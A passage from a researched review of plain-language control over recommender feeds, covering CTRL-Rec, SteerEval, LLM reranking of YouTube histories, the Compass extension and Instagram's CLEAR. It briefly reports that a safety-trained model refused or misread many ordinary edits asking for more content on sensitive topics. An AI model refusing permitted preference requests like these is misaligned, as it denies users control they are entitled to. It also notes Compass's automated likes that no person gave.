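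The simulated user had two big advantages, because it could see the list it was aiming for and the researchers counted only its best attempt. The target list came from an engagement-trained recommender. The test therefore measured the range of lists that requests can produce, not whether any of them suited the person asking.

The researchers then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each spent eight minutes looking for ideal recommendations with the filters alone and eight with both the filters and CTRL-Rec. The researchers varied the order. The recommendations started from each person's own ratings. Participants answered the survey questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

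| Measure | Filters and requests | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to control | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Could express preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Took a lot of effort | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% |
| Films already watched | 5% | 15% |

The clearest improvement was in how well people could express what they wanted. The gains in control and satisfaction were barely statistically significant (p = 0.046 for each). The differences in effort and in "Interested" clicks could easily be due to chance. Carroll and colleagues conclude that CTRL-Rec raised satisfaction without reducing engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a modest fall.

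Participants also knew when they had the new feature, and some were personal contacts of the researchers. The participants were film enthusiasts aged 21 to 36, who may find it easier than most people to describe a film they would like. One still chose to keep the request vague, saying "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want".

### Asking for no films where the dog dies

Some recommenders write a short profile of a user's tastes from their past ratings and recommend films that fit it. The user edits this profile instead of making separate requests. Researchers had mostly tested such systems by changing the genre in the profile, which is an easy test because an ordinary filter can handle genre too. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) added subjects that people might have good reason to avoid but that few services let them filter. They took these from Does the Dog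 Die, a website where people vote on whether a film contains upsetting things.

Their main tests covered 19 genres and 75 content warnings. For each one, they took ten MovieLens users, had Llama 3.1 8B write their profiles, and added a sentence such as "The user \*does not want\* to see movies where the dog dies." The system then ranked 100 films, half of which had the genre or warning, once with the original profile and once with the edited one.

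They scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen film with the feature ranks above a randomly chosen film without it. Random order gives 0.5. After the edit, AUC should rise if the user asked for more of the feature and fall if they asked for less.

| Method | Asked for more | Asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model scores each film | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Same, with a one-sentence profile | +0.065 | −0.023 |
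| Same, but a model rewrites the whole profile | +0.059 | −0.038 |
| Embedding similarity | +0.064 | +0.047 |

Most changes went in the right direction, but they were small. A change of −0.027 reverses the order of about 67 of the 2,500 possible pairs between the 50 films that have the feature and the 50 that don't. Rewriting the profile worked better than adding a sentence, perhaps because it removed older statements that contradicted the request. Zhou and colleagues report extremely low p-values, but they treated 940 tests on the same ten users as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

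When users asked for less of something, the embedding method recommended more of it. A profile that mentions dogs dying, even to rule it out, resembles descriptions of films where dogs die. This result doesn't show that CTRL-Rec would have the same problem, because the embedding model had no training on recommendations and CTRL-Rec's training requests included exclusions.

Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, trained one version of a film recommender on profiles listing only what people liked, and another on profiles that also listed dislikes. Changing a like to a dislike, such as "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror", consistently reduced recommendations of that genre only in the version trained on dislikes. Writing a profile took more than ten seconds, but the recurring steps were fast in both versions, with about 20 milliseconds to turn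 a profile into numbers and less than one to score the films.

Zhou and colleagues found that familiar features were much easier to steer than unusual ones. They also ran a version in which each film's description stated whether the film had the feature.

| Type of request | Asked for more | Asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | +0.110 | −0.065 |
| Genre, with the answer supplied | +0.166 | −0.150 |
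| Content warning | +0.032 | −0.017 |
| Content warning, with the answer supplied | +0.121 | −0.172 |

Asking to avoid films where the dog dies changed the AUC by just −0.001. When the descriptions said whether a content warning applied, the model could avoid films with that warning about as easily as it avoided genres. The model could therefore follow these requests, but it otherwise often couldn't identify the films they applied to, because it had only each film's title and a short plot description. A larger model would have more information about famous films. This problem may be smaller on social media, where a model can process the full text of a post, but a vague caption would still leave out what a video contains.

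Safety training caused a different kind of failure. Zhou and colleagues left 53 content warnings out of their main results because the model had refused or badly misread more than a quarter of the edits in at least one direction. This happened most often with requests for *more* content involving prejudice, graphic images or certain mental health topics.

### Closer personal fit and more extreme videos

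A language model can also rerank posts without a request from the user, by judging which ones fit what the user has been watching. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this would also promote harmful material. They used the real YouTube histories of 97 US adults from 2021 and 2022, which automated accounts had replayed, recording the 30 videos YouTube suggested next.

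The researchers gave three language models summaries of the last ten videos and the 30 suggestions, and told them to rank the suggestions by personal fit. In a separate run, they also told the models to favour a wider range of topics and political views and to rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower. The main analysis covers 76 people with right-leaning histories, because the data contained few left-leaning ones. The scores below are AUCs, so 0.5 means a ranking neither favours nor disfavours a given kind of video.

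| Ranking | Most like the video watched next | Same political side | Conspiratorial or extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's order | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fit only | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.8, fit only | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fit only | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with limits | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8, with limits | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
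| GPT-5.6 Sol, with limits | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

All three models improved personal fit, but two of them, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8, also ranked conspiratorial or extreme videos higher. The share of such videos in the top five suggestions, with higher positions counting more, rose from 20% in YouTube's order to 35% with either model. The embedding method also ranked them higher, though it doesn't use a language model for ranking, so the cause seems to be close matching to a person's history.

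GPT-5.6 Sol didn't clearly rank these videos higher. In a related experiment, it refused 590 of 600 explicit requests to favour the viewer's political side, so its safety training may also have affected the ordinary ranking. A platform that switches language models could therefore change what people see without changing the prompt.

The labels for conspiratorial or extreme videos came from GPT-4o-mini. In a check of 300 videos, human reviewers disagreed with 38% of its positive labels. Some of the apparent rise may have come from videos that were strongly partisan but not extreme.

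Adding the limits brought harmful videos below YouTube's level with all three models. It also removed most of the gain in personal fit, although the rankings still fitted people's viewing about as well as YouTube's order or slightly better. Ghasemian and colleagues chose the limits themselves, and some viewers might have objected to them. The results also don't show what would happen if viewers could type requests. Someone who asked for "more like what I've been watching" might get the same rise in extreme videos, while someone tired of angry politics could ask for less of it.

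### Obeying a request and helping the person

A feed steered in plain language must follow requests to be useful, and one that shows more dying dogs after a user asks for fewer has failed. But passing a steering test doesn't show that the user is better off. *Textual User Taste* (2026), a study of written profiles for a music recommender, states that its steering test checks for the intended changes "rather than measuring user satisfaction".

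*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether language models can predict user satisfaction, using a tool that writes personalised reports on scientific research. Four models saw the same material as the real users and tried to predict which parts those users had disliked. The models did no better than always answering "liked", which would have been right two-thirds of the time because the test included two liked parts for every disliked one. Judging whether a film has zombies in it is easier than judging whether somebody will be glad they watched it, so CTRL-Rec's training examples may be good enough for following requests and still be a poor guide to what benefits the user.

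The Letterboxd study asked people how satisfied they were before they had watched any of the films, so a person could be pleased with a list of serious documentaries and never start one. Zhou and colleagues also leave out how long the effect of an edit lasts and how much work it takes to keep a profile up to date. They mention that their test can't cover the request "do not encourage me to watch more than two movies per week". A recommender could follow it only by getting the person to watch less, which no measure based on the order of the films would count as a success.

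## Keeping a YouTube Shorts feed in line with changing wishes

Tests of typed requests usually measure what a system recommends straight after the request. But people use a feed for months, and a request that works on the first day may have little effect by the tenth. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) give three reasons in *Compass*: people forget about settings they made outside the feed, their wishes change, and the recommender keeps learning from what they watch, including videos they later wish they had skipped. The researchers built a browser extension, also called Compass, that collects people's preferences while they watch Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, and keeps adjusting the feed to match.

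Studies of the buttons that platforms already provide give some idea of how serious these problems are.

### YouTube's buttons in 2022

The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, ran the largest test. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 volunteers used its browser extension, which randomly assigned each of them to a group, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*. All but one group got a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube. Depending on the group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four ordinary signals, such as "Not interested", or did nothing. Research assistants then judged whether videos that YouTube recommended later were too similar to the ones volunteers had rejected.

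By this measure, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" only 11%, according to Mozilla's *Does this button work?*.

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) reported much better results from automated accounts they ran in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic, using the same method each time. The table shows how much each method reduced unwanted recommendations.

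| Method | Mozilla's volunteers | Automated accounts (homepage) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The two studies counted unwanted videos differently, but persistence probably explains much of the gap in their results. Volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each over up to seven months, and kept watching YouTube in between. The automated accounts pressed the same button repeatedly and watched nothing else. "Don't recommend channel" did about equally well in both studies, perhaps because one press covers a whole channel. Even for the automated accounts, no method clearly reduced how often the unwanted topic appeared in the recommendations beside a playing video.

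### How seldom people press them

Liu and colleagues also surveyed US adults who used YouTube, and 44% had never heard of the "Not interested" button. Among those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it.

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) found that only about 29% of users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou gave any negative feedback during a month in 2022. Of those who did, 60% flagged fewer than one in every thousand videos they saw, which is fewer than five in the month for somebody who watched the median of 4,623 videos. Watch time could not have made up for the missing feedback, because people watched about as much of the videos they flagged as of the ones they didn't.

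Making the button easier to reach may help. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos from volunteers with the one-click button and 37 from those without it. People varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. It became significant when Mozilla left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, but the button could have pushed people over that limit, so excluding them may have biased the comparison. Only about a third of the people who had the button pressed it, although they had volunteered for a study of unwanted videos.

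People also give up on buttons that seem weak. One person interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) used "Not interested" less after finding that it removed closely related posts but not loosely related ones. More elaborate tools may get even less regular use. The people who tried Pilot, the feed builder tested by Goyal and colleagues, mostly expected to press the simple buttons while reading, but to open the keyword filters only when setting up a feed or occasionally tidying it.

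### How a feed drifts back

Even when a request works, its effect can wear off. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues tested this on TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), using automated accounts that watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. They copied each account's viewing history onto new accounts, so that several could start with the same history and then behave differently.

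In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and under 5% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The button worked well for accounts that used it every time, although TikTok hides it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press.

The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again after 200 videos of showing disinterest. They counted a relapse when such an account received clearly more videos on the topic than its twin, which kept showing disinterest.

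| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Someone who asked not to see cooking videos but starts watching them again may well want them back, while someone who returns to gambling videos while trying to quit gambling would want the old request to hold. Both users behave the same way, so the platform can only tell them apart by asking.

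YouTube Shorts also responds strongly to watch time. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) found that small differences in how long automated viewers watched videos on a topic changed how much of that topic they received next. But Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, point out in *Mend the Measurement Gap* that the same number of seconds can mean different things for a short video and a long one.

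### How Compass works

Compass uses this sensitivity to correct the feed. If a few minutes of viewing can move a feed away from what somebody wants, software can move it back by watching videos for them.

A user starts by typing a short title, such as "birds", and choosing "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the title into a *rubric* of up to five bullet points describing what the preference covers. The rubric for "birds" might include wild birds in their habitat and tips on identifying them. The user can edit the rubric.

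YouTube loads upcoming Shorts before the user reaches them, which gives Compass a little time to check each one. A small language model describes each video using its title, tags and similar details, plus three still images. The software then converts the description and the rubric into embeddings, the lists of numbers that CTRL-Rec also uses, and measures how similar they are. Because "Avoid" is a setting separate from the text, Compass doesn't have the problem Zhou and colleagues found, where a request to avoid dying dogs brought up more of them.

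What happens next depends on the match:

- If a video clearly fits a "See More" preference, a small label appears beside it, which the user can open to correct a mistake.
- If the match is doubtful, a question appears. A video of a swearing parrot might prompt one about whether the user wants more like it. If the answer is yes, the language model revises the rubric, perhaps by adding pet birds.
- If a video clearly fits an "Avoid" preference, Compass deletes it from the page before the user sees it.

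Compass also suggests new preferences when a user likes or dislikes a video, and periodically shows a summary of what they have been watching. The dislike trigger would now need to be replaced, because YouTube began removing the dislike button from Shorts in June 2026 (Tubefilter, 2026). YouTube said a dislike could mean anything from bad sound to a difference in taste, and that it would rely on "Not interested" and "Don't recommend this channel" instead.

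To correct drift, Compass tracks the share of videos in the user's feed over the past 48 hours that match each "See More" preference. If the share falls below 6%, or 12 videos in 200, it searches YouTube for the topic, then plays and likes some of the results in a background tab. YouTube's recommender treats this as the user's own behaviour and should start suggesting more videos on that topic. If that takes too long, Compass inserts a matching video directly when the user next swipes.

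The rubrics did not improve the matching. When participants later judged 408 pairings of a video with a preference, scores from embedding the bare title matched their judgments better than scores from embedding the rubric (an AUC of 0.90 against 0.84, before users had added any examples). The difference was largest for broad topics. The model expanded "lifestyle", for example, into sleep hygiene and stress management, which the person might not have meant. The researchers kept the rubrics anyway because they gave people something concrete to read and change.

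### Ten days with two versions

Barua and colleagues recruited 15 people through personal contacts, 14 of them aged 18 to 24. Eight used Compass and seven used a reduced version. Like Compass, the reduced version let people write preferences. It removed videos they wanted to avoid and did one round of background viewing for each new "See More" preference. After that, they had to open a separate page and press a button to correct the feed again. All participants were invited to complete up to five half-hour sessions on a computer over ten days.

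| Measure | Compass | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Videos matching an "Avoid" preference | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Rounds of background viewing, per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 84.1 | 83.2 |

The differences in usability and in videos to avoid were not statistically significant. The feeds were about equally varied, so Compass does not seem to have produced more matches by narrowing the feed. Its users also felt significantly more in control. They rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but with so few people those differences could be due to chance.

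In 76 of the 92 changes that the first row counts for Compass, users marked a video as a good or bad example of a preference, mostly while watching. The reduced version apparently had no such feature. Without those 76, Compass users made two changes each, and the other group made only one in total. People clearly answer more questions when prompted, but this is weaker evidence that their wishes were changing, since most answers only clarified what an existing preference meant.

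### Where the extra matches came from

Barua and colleagues counted a video as wanted if their software matched it to one of the person's "See More" preferences. They did not ask participants whether they wanted each video. They measured both groups this way, but Compass used nearly the same method to decide which videos to insert and when to start its background viewing. If the software wrongly matched stress-management videos to somebody's "lifestyle" preference, Compass could fill the feed with them and they would then be counted as wanted.

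But direct insertion can explain only a little of the difference. Compass inserted 107 videos over 36 sessions, about three per session. If people watched 80 videos in half an hour, three insertions would raise the share of matching videos by roughly 4 percentage points, while the gap between the groups was 29 points. Barua and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the additional background viewing, which changed what YouTube itself recommended.

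Participants' preferences could also change to match the feed. Participants often wrote a preference after seeing something they liked, and Compass users added 18 of their 80 preferences from prompts in the feed. The researchers scored each session against the preferences a person had at the end of it. If someone saw several Beatles videos and then added "Beatles history", the session would therefore score as a better match even though YouTube had shown the same videos.

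Watch time is better evidence, because people could still swipe away. With Compass, matching videos made up 49.3% of people's feeds but 58.7% of their watch time, so people stayed with them longer than with other videos. With the reduced version, the two shares were almost equal. People may have spent part of the extra time reading the labels and questions, which appeared on the matching videos.

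The study gives less support to the idea that feeds need constant correction. With the reduced version, the share of videos matching people's preferences rose by about 6 percentage points per session instead of falling. With Compass, the share started high and stayed level. At that rate the reduced version would have caught up around the seventh session, though a trend over three to five sessions may not last. Compass may mainly help by matching a feed to people's preferences sooner.

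The conditions made drift unlikely, though. Barua and colleagues asked participants not to watch YouTube outside the sessions, or to use another account if they did. Someone who scrolls for hours a day on a phone would give the recommender far more behaviour to learn from than the roughly two hours it received here.

The groups also differed from the start. The researchers assigned people to them alternately, and five of the seven people with the reduced version normally used short-video apps for more than two hours a day, while none of the Compass users did. Heavier users might have stronger habits or less patience for settings, and in groups this small, this difference could affect any of the results.

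No group used the ordinary Shorts feed, so the study can't show how much either version improved on it. The study also didn't test the automatic background viewing and the questions separately. If the background viewing produced most of the benefit, YouTube could get that benefit more simply by giving a typed preference a lasting weight in its own ranking.

### What people said, and what they asked for

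One person with the reduced version forgot about it completely, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". Another couldn't tell whether their preferences were too vague, because nothing on the screen showed how the software had interpreted them.

Users could forget in the same way about Your Custom Feed, YouTube's own feature for typing in what they want to watch. They have to open it from the top of the Home page, and it doesn't directly change the main feed, although YouTube says that videos watched there may influence the main recommendations. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*, reports that by October 2026 viewers in the United States could keep three custom feeds, or eight with a paid Premium account, and that a prompt expired after 30 days without use.

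Compass users generally found it easy to use and said that watching Shorts felt much the same as before. One, whose feed had been full of classic rock, was pleased when videos about producing electronic music began to appear. Another expected all their preferences to appear about equally often, but they didn't. A third saw many irrelevant videos at first but said the feed became "dramatically better" by the second or third session. The measured share of matching videos shows no such improvement, but the measurement ignored the examples people had marked, so it could have missed gains from that feedback.

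Compass interrupted people about once every two minutes, showing 506 labels, questions and suggestions in all. People swiped past 72% of them and gave a usable answer to 16%. They answered a third of the questions about doubtful matches but responded to only 9% of the labels on clear ones, so asking only when the software is unsure seems sensible. After ten days, Compass users gave an average of 3.6 out of 5 when asked whether they would like to use the system often, which is fairly lukewarm.

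The background viewing sends YouTube likes that no person gave, and if many people used such software, those likes could distort what YouTube recommends to everybody else. Compass also depends on how the Shorts website loads its videos, and it doesn't yet work on phones, where people watch most short videos.

Many of the preferences may also not have been reflective. Barua and colleagues illustrate Compass with an imaginary user who realises she watches too many video-game clips and asks to avoid them, but in the study the two groups together wrote 13 preferences for more gaming videos and three for fewer. Most preferences named a topic, such as football or recipes, and few concerned the pace of the feed, its variety or compulsive watching. Barua and colleagues think this is partly because people who are asked about the video on the screen tend to think about its subject. Someone who would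 rather spend less time on Shorts could use Compass for ten days without being asked about that.

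## Instagram's editable list of interests

Compass had to influence YouTube from outside, by playing and liking videos in a background tab. Instagram can put a user's request directly into its own recommender, using a system called CLEAR. The system, described in *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues at Meta, 2026), powers Your Algorithm, the list of interests that users have been able to edit since late 2025.

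The list starts with topics Instagram infers the user likes. The user can remove a topic, type in a new one or name topics to see less of. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), changes to the list apply to the main feed, Reels and the Explore page. When Instagram recommends a post because of an interest on the list, it adds a label such as "From Running", which the user can tap to change their preferences. Users can't ask for fewer ads, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* (2026).

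Guo and colleagues illustrate CLEAR with a user who adds painting to the list and suppresses reality TV. The system processes these two edits differently, and Meta has published much better evidence about adding interests than about suppressing them.

### How a topic gets onto the list

Suppose Instagram itself had added reality TV to the list. A language model reads a condensed record of the user's recent activity and proposes interests. Because the model can propose something plausible that has little to do with what the user did, separate software then checks the user's history for evidence. It searches for related videos by comparing their content with the phrase "reality TV" and by looking at which videos the same people tend to engage with. Instagram keeps the interest only if it finds at least three supporting events. If the same few videos support both "reality TV" and "dating shows",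 it can treat the two interests as duplicates.

Some events are better evidence of an interest than others. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models infer interests, sets explicit rules for weighing them. Several of these researchers also worked on CLEAR. Two deliberate actions, such as likes, are enough to support an interest. Without likes, it takes three long views, because a person may be distracted or a video may be playing automatically. More than three quick skips cancel the interest. The language models tested were poor at counting these signals and linking them to the right interest, which is a good reason to check the evidence separately.

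Requiring more evidence makes the list more accurate but less complete. Guo and colleagues compared the inferred interests with a reference profile written by another language model. With no evidence requirement, 69.9% of the inferred interests matched the reference. The three-event rule raised that to 77.4%, but the share of reference interests that the list included fell from 46.2% to 28.7%.

Users were more generous than the language model. In a separate review, 393 people rated 7,261 interests that Instagram displayed to them, and judged about 88.5% accurate. They gave these reasons for rejecting the others:

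| Reason | Share of rejected interests |
|---|---|
| Had viewed the content without being interested in it | 41% |
| The interest had been a passing one | 29% |
| No personal interest | 21% |
| Other | about 9% |

In the top two groups, the system had usually detected something the person did watch but wrongly treated it as a lasting interest. Someone who spent two weeks reading about a friend's illness could reject the topic for either reason. These two groups make up about 8% of all the interests people rated, so this kind of mistake was fairly uncommon, at least among the interests that had passed Instagram's checks.

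An interest label can accurately describe what a user watched even if they don't want more of it. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), a paper from Google, reports a survey in which thousands of people looked at videos they remembered watching and at an interest label that a language model had written for them. Over 80% said the label described the videos very or extremely closely, but 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the subject.

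The 88.5% figure also doesn't count interests missing from the list. Guo and colleagues measured these in a test where users confirmed interests a system had proposed and added any it had missed. About 81% of the first ten interests from Meta's small language model were correct, but those ten covered only 29% of the interests users had confirmed or added. Much of this gap was unavoidable, because ten entries can't cover thirty interests. Still, a missing interest is harder to correct than a wrong one, because the user has to remember it without seeing it on the screen.

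### Adding painting

When the user types "painting", Instagram converts it into a standard form and runs the same safety checks it uses on inferred interests. If the request fails, the user sees an error message. Otherwise, Instagram stores the interest separately from the inferred ones and gives it precedence. An inferred interest can disappear as the evidence for it gets old, but an added one stays until the user changes it. An added interest also doesn't need three supporting events, since the user may never have watched a video about painting.

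The system then has to find some. It uses four methods:

- A text search looks for "painting" and for variations on the phrase that take account of the user's other interests.
- An embedding search looks for videos whose lists of numbers are close to the list for "painting", much as CTRL-Rec does with films.
- A behavioural search starts from related videos the user has engaged with and finds others that appeal to the same people. These must also match the topic.
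- A generative model suggests videos for this particular user and interest.

A small model discards any videos that aren't about painting, and the rest join the ordinary candidates. If the user has no history with painting, the behavioural search has no data to start from, so the first videos come mainly from the text and embedding searches. These videos may be about painting but not much like anything this user enjoys.

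A second difficulty is that the ordinary prediction models would probably score a new candidate, such as a watercolour lesson, too low for it to appear, because there is little evidence that this user would watch it. Instagram temporarily raises the scores of videos that match a new interest, which is similar to raising α in the blended score. It can also reserve a few of the top positions for them, which is a stronger measure because a video appears even if the models predict that the user will skip it.

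If every painting video got this help, painting could soon take over the feed. Instagram therefore keeps a running count of how much the user has recently seen of each interest, including videos from the ordinary recommender. The count shrinks over time. While it is high, painting videos get a smaller boost, and when it falls, the system looks for more of them.

Instagram used to update these counts once a day, so it could have kept promoting painting all afternoon to someone who had already seen plenty of it that morning. In a six-day experiment that randomly assigned users to the old or new version, updating the counts in real time and adjusting the limits reduced Meta's measure of flooding by 15.4%. The paper doesn't define a day with flooding or give the original rate, so it's hard to know how much difference users would have noticed.

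A request can also fade from the feed, which is the problem Compass tried to solve with background viewing. An earlier version of CLEAR stopped searching for videos on an interest once the interest reached a fixed age. The newer version reserves some searches for the latest requests and gives the rest to interests the user has seen least of recently. In a seven-day randomised test against the old version, this raised by 8.3% the share of interests for which users watched a matching video for at least three seconds. Older interests must also pass a threshold for recent views, so an interest seems to stop getting these searches when the user stops watching videos about it, even though it stays on the list.

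### How often the videos arrive

When users added new interests and then watched more than ten videos, Instagram showed them at least one matching video that same day for 79.6% of those interests, on average. One video is an easy standard to meet, but for 82.6% of eligible users, at least 5% of recommendations were videos matching their declared interests.

Instagram's own software decided which videos counted as matches. To check it, Guo and colleagues ran a sample of the videos through a separate AI model, which rated 87.2% of the matches as on topic, weighted by how often users saw them. This model had agreed with human reviewers on 93% to 98% of 137 test pairs. Some of the 79.6% must therefore be false matches. If every new interest had received only one match and 12.8% of those were off topic, the true figure would be about 69%. It's probably higher, because many people would have received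 several matches.

The recommender would have shown people some of these videos even without CLEAR. To measure what CLEAR added, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to five groups. The first had the full system, and each of the others had one part fewer than the group before it.

| Part removed, in order | Loss in same-day delivery (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Higher scores for new interests | 8.7 |
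| Reserved top positions | 11.1 |
| Filters for unwanted topics | No measurable change |
| The four dedicated searches | 13.7 |
| Total | 33.5 |

If the full system also delivered videos for roughly 80% of new interests in this test, about 46% would have received one with all of these parts switched off. This is only an estimate, because the test used a slightly narrower definition of delivery than the 79.6% figure. It would mean that more than half of the apparently successful requests did not need CLEAR. That could be because people often add interests they are already watching, as Compass users did when videos in the feed prompted them to write preferences.

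The searches made the largest difference, which supports the argument that reranking isn't enough if the pool contains nothing the user asked for. But each part's measured effect depends on the order of removal. The researchers removed the searches after the boosts and reserved positions, so many of the videos the searches found would have already ranked too low to appear. Had they removed the searches first, the loss might have been larger. Among the first 16 videos after an edit, each of the three parts accounted for 12 to 13 points.

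### Suppressing reality TV

Instagram also stores suppressed topics separately, so later viewing cannot put reality TV back on the user's list. Keeping reality TV out of the feed is harder because Instagram sorts videos into clusters, and its existing filter removes only those in a suppressed cluster. The filter could miss a comedian's reaction to a dating show, for example, if Instagram had placed that video in a comedy cluster.

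Guo and colleagues tried to catch more of these by adding a penalty that moved similar videos down the ranking. They randomly gave some users the existing filter alone and others the filter plus the penalty, then measured the share of suppressed interests that still appeared in users' recommendations.

| Time since the edit | Reduction in reappearance compared with the filter alone |
|---|---|
| Same day | 11.8% |
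| 7 days | 21.8% |
| 14 days | 15.3% |
| 28 days | 24.0% |

The penalty was still helping after four weeks, longer than most trials of steerable feeds lasted. But these are relative reductions, and the paper doesn't report how often suppressed interests came back. Whatever that rate was with the filter alone, more than three-quarters of the reappearances remained with the penalty. For example, if half of the suppressed interests had reappeared at 28 days with the filter alone, 38% would have done so with the penalty.

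Guo and colleagues also didn't compare the filter with having no filter. Meta has therefore shown that one version of suppression works better than another, but not how well either version keeps out a subject that someone asks to avoid. This may not matter much for reality TV, but it would matter a great deal to the Facebook user who kept getting distressing medical posts. A penalty also can't guarantee what Trattner calls an exclusion.

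### More likes, less viewing

Guo and colleagues also looked at what people did with the recommended videos. For users who had declared at least one interest, they compared videos that matched a declared interest with the other videos Instagram recommended to the same people. They also compared the matching videos with videos people had found through Instagram's search.

| Response to requested videos | Compared with other recommendations | Compared with search results |
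|---|---|---|
| Likes | 11.55% against 9.90% | 1.9 times the rate |
| Positive taps on feed controls for each negative one | 6.44 against 2.95 | Not reported |
| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 points more | 8.4 points fewer |
| Viewing time each time a video appeared | 10% less | 26% more |

By likes and feedback, people preferred the requested videos to the rest of the feed. By skips and viewing time, they preferred the rest.

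This comparison is descriptive. The users were the same, but the videos were not randomly assigned to them, so the two sets may have differed in length, quality or position in the feed. The search comparison is even weaker because people behave differently when scanning search results than when scrolling.

The extra skips probably explain only part of the lost viewing time. If people skipped 40% of ordinary recommendations within three seconds, they would stay with 60% of those videos and 58.4% of the requested ones, a drop of less than 3%. For extra skips to account for the whole 10%, people would have to skip about five out of six ordinary recommendations. It's more likely that they also left the requested videos they didn't skip sooner, or that those videos were shorter. The paper doesn't report the videos' lengths or how much of each one people watched.

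One possible cause is that the requested videos matched people's interests less well. Some were off topic, and even an on-topic video can be wrong for the person. Someone who asked for painting might want slow oil-painting lessons and get sped-up clips with loud music. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that people's sense of whether a video matches their interests depends on its audio, production style and mood as well as its topic. CLEAR checks new candidates mainly for topic. The extra likes don't rule out this explanation, since the requested videos could have included more that people liked and also more that they didn't.

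The way Instagram picks the other videos probably matters too. It chose them largely because its models predicted that people would engage with them, and Meta has been making those models better at increasing viewing time. *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, as saying that ranking changes in the third quarter of 2026 raised time spent on Instagram Reels by more than 4%, partly through "richer watch time signals". Requested videos had extra help to get past the same models. Letting in videos that the models had scored lower would be expected to reduce viewing time somewhat, even if the matching was good.

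Another explanation is that people may watch less of a subject they know little about. The gap might then close as they learn more or as Instagram gets better at choosing painting videos they like. The live experiment in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* is some evidence against novelty alone being the cause. A language model suggested new interests related to what each person already watched, and the recommender looked for videos on them. People were 13.6% more likely to watch these videos, when shown them, than videos chosen for their established interests.

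But the new-interest videos also appeared 40.9% less often, because Google's models ranked familiar subjects higher. The ones that did get through may have been unusually strong. Instagram, by contrast, made it easier for requested videos to get through. The two results are compatible if how strictly videos are selected matters more than whether their subject is new. Some of the interests on Instagram also weren't new, since users can promote one that is already on their list.

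People may also have asked for things they wish they watched. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested recommendations that follow such wishes. They trained models to predict how much a person would "actually" and "ideally" want to read a news article, then offered each new participant an article picked using one of these predictions. Among the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles, 40% of those offered the "ideal" article chose to read it, compared with 52% of those offered the "actual" one. Everyone then read their article, whatever they had chosen, and answered questions on a seven-point scale.

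| Average rating after reading | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Time well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |

Instagram users could therefore view less and feel that they had spent their time better. The likes are harder to explain this way, because Khambatta's participants said they liked the "ideal" articles less. But people might press like to show approval of a serious video they didn't enjoy. Guo and colleagues don't report which interests people added. If most added subjects such as football, as many Compass users did, few of the requests were aspirational.

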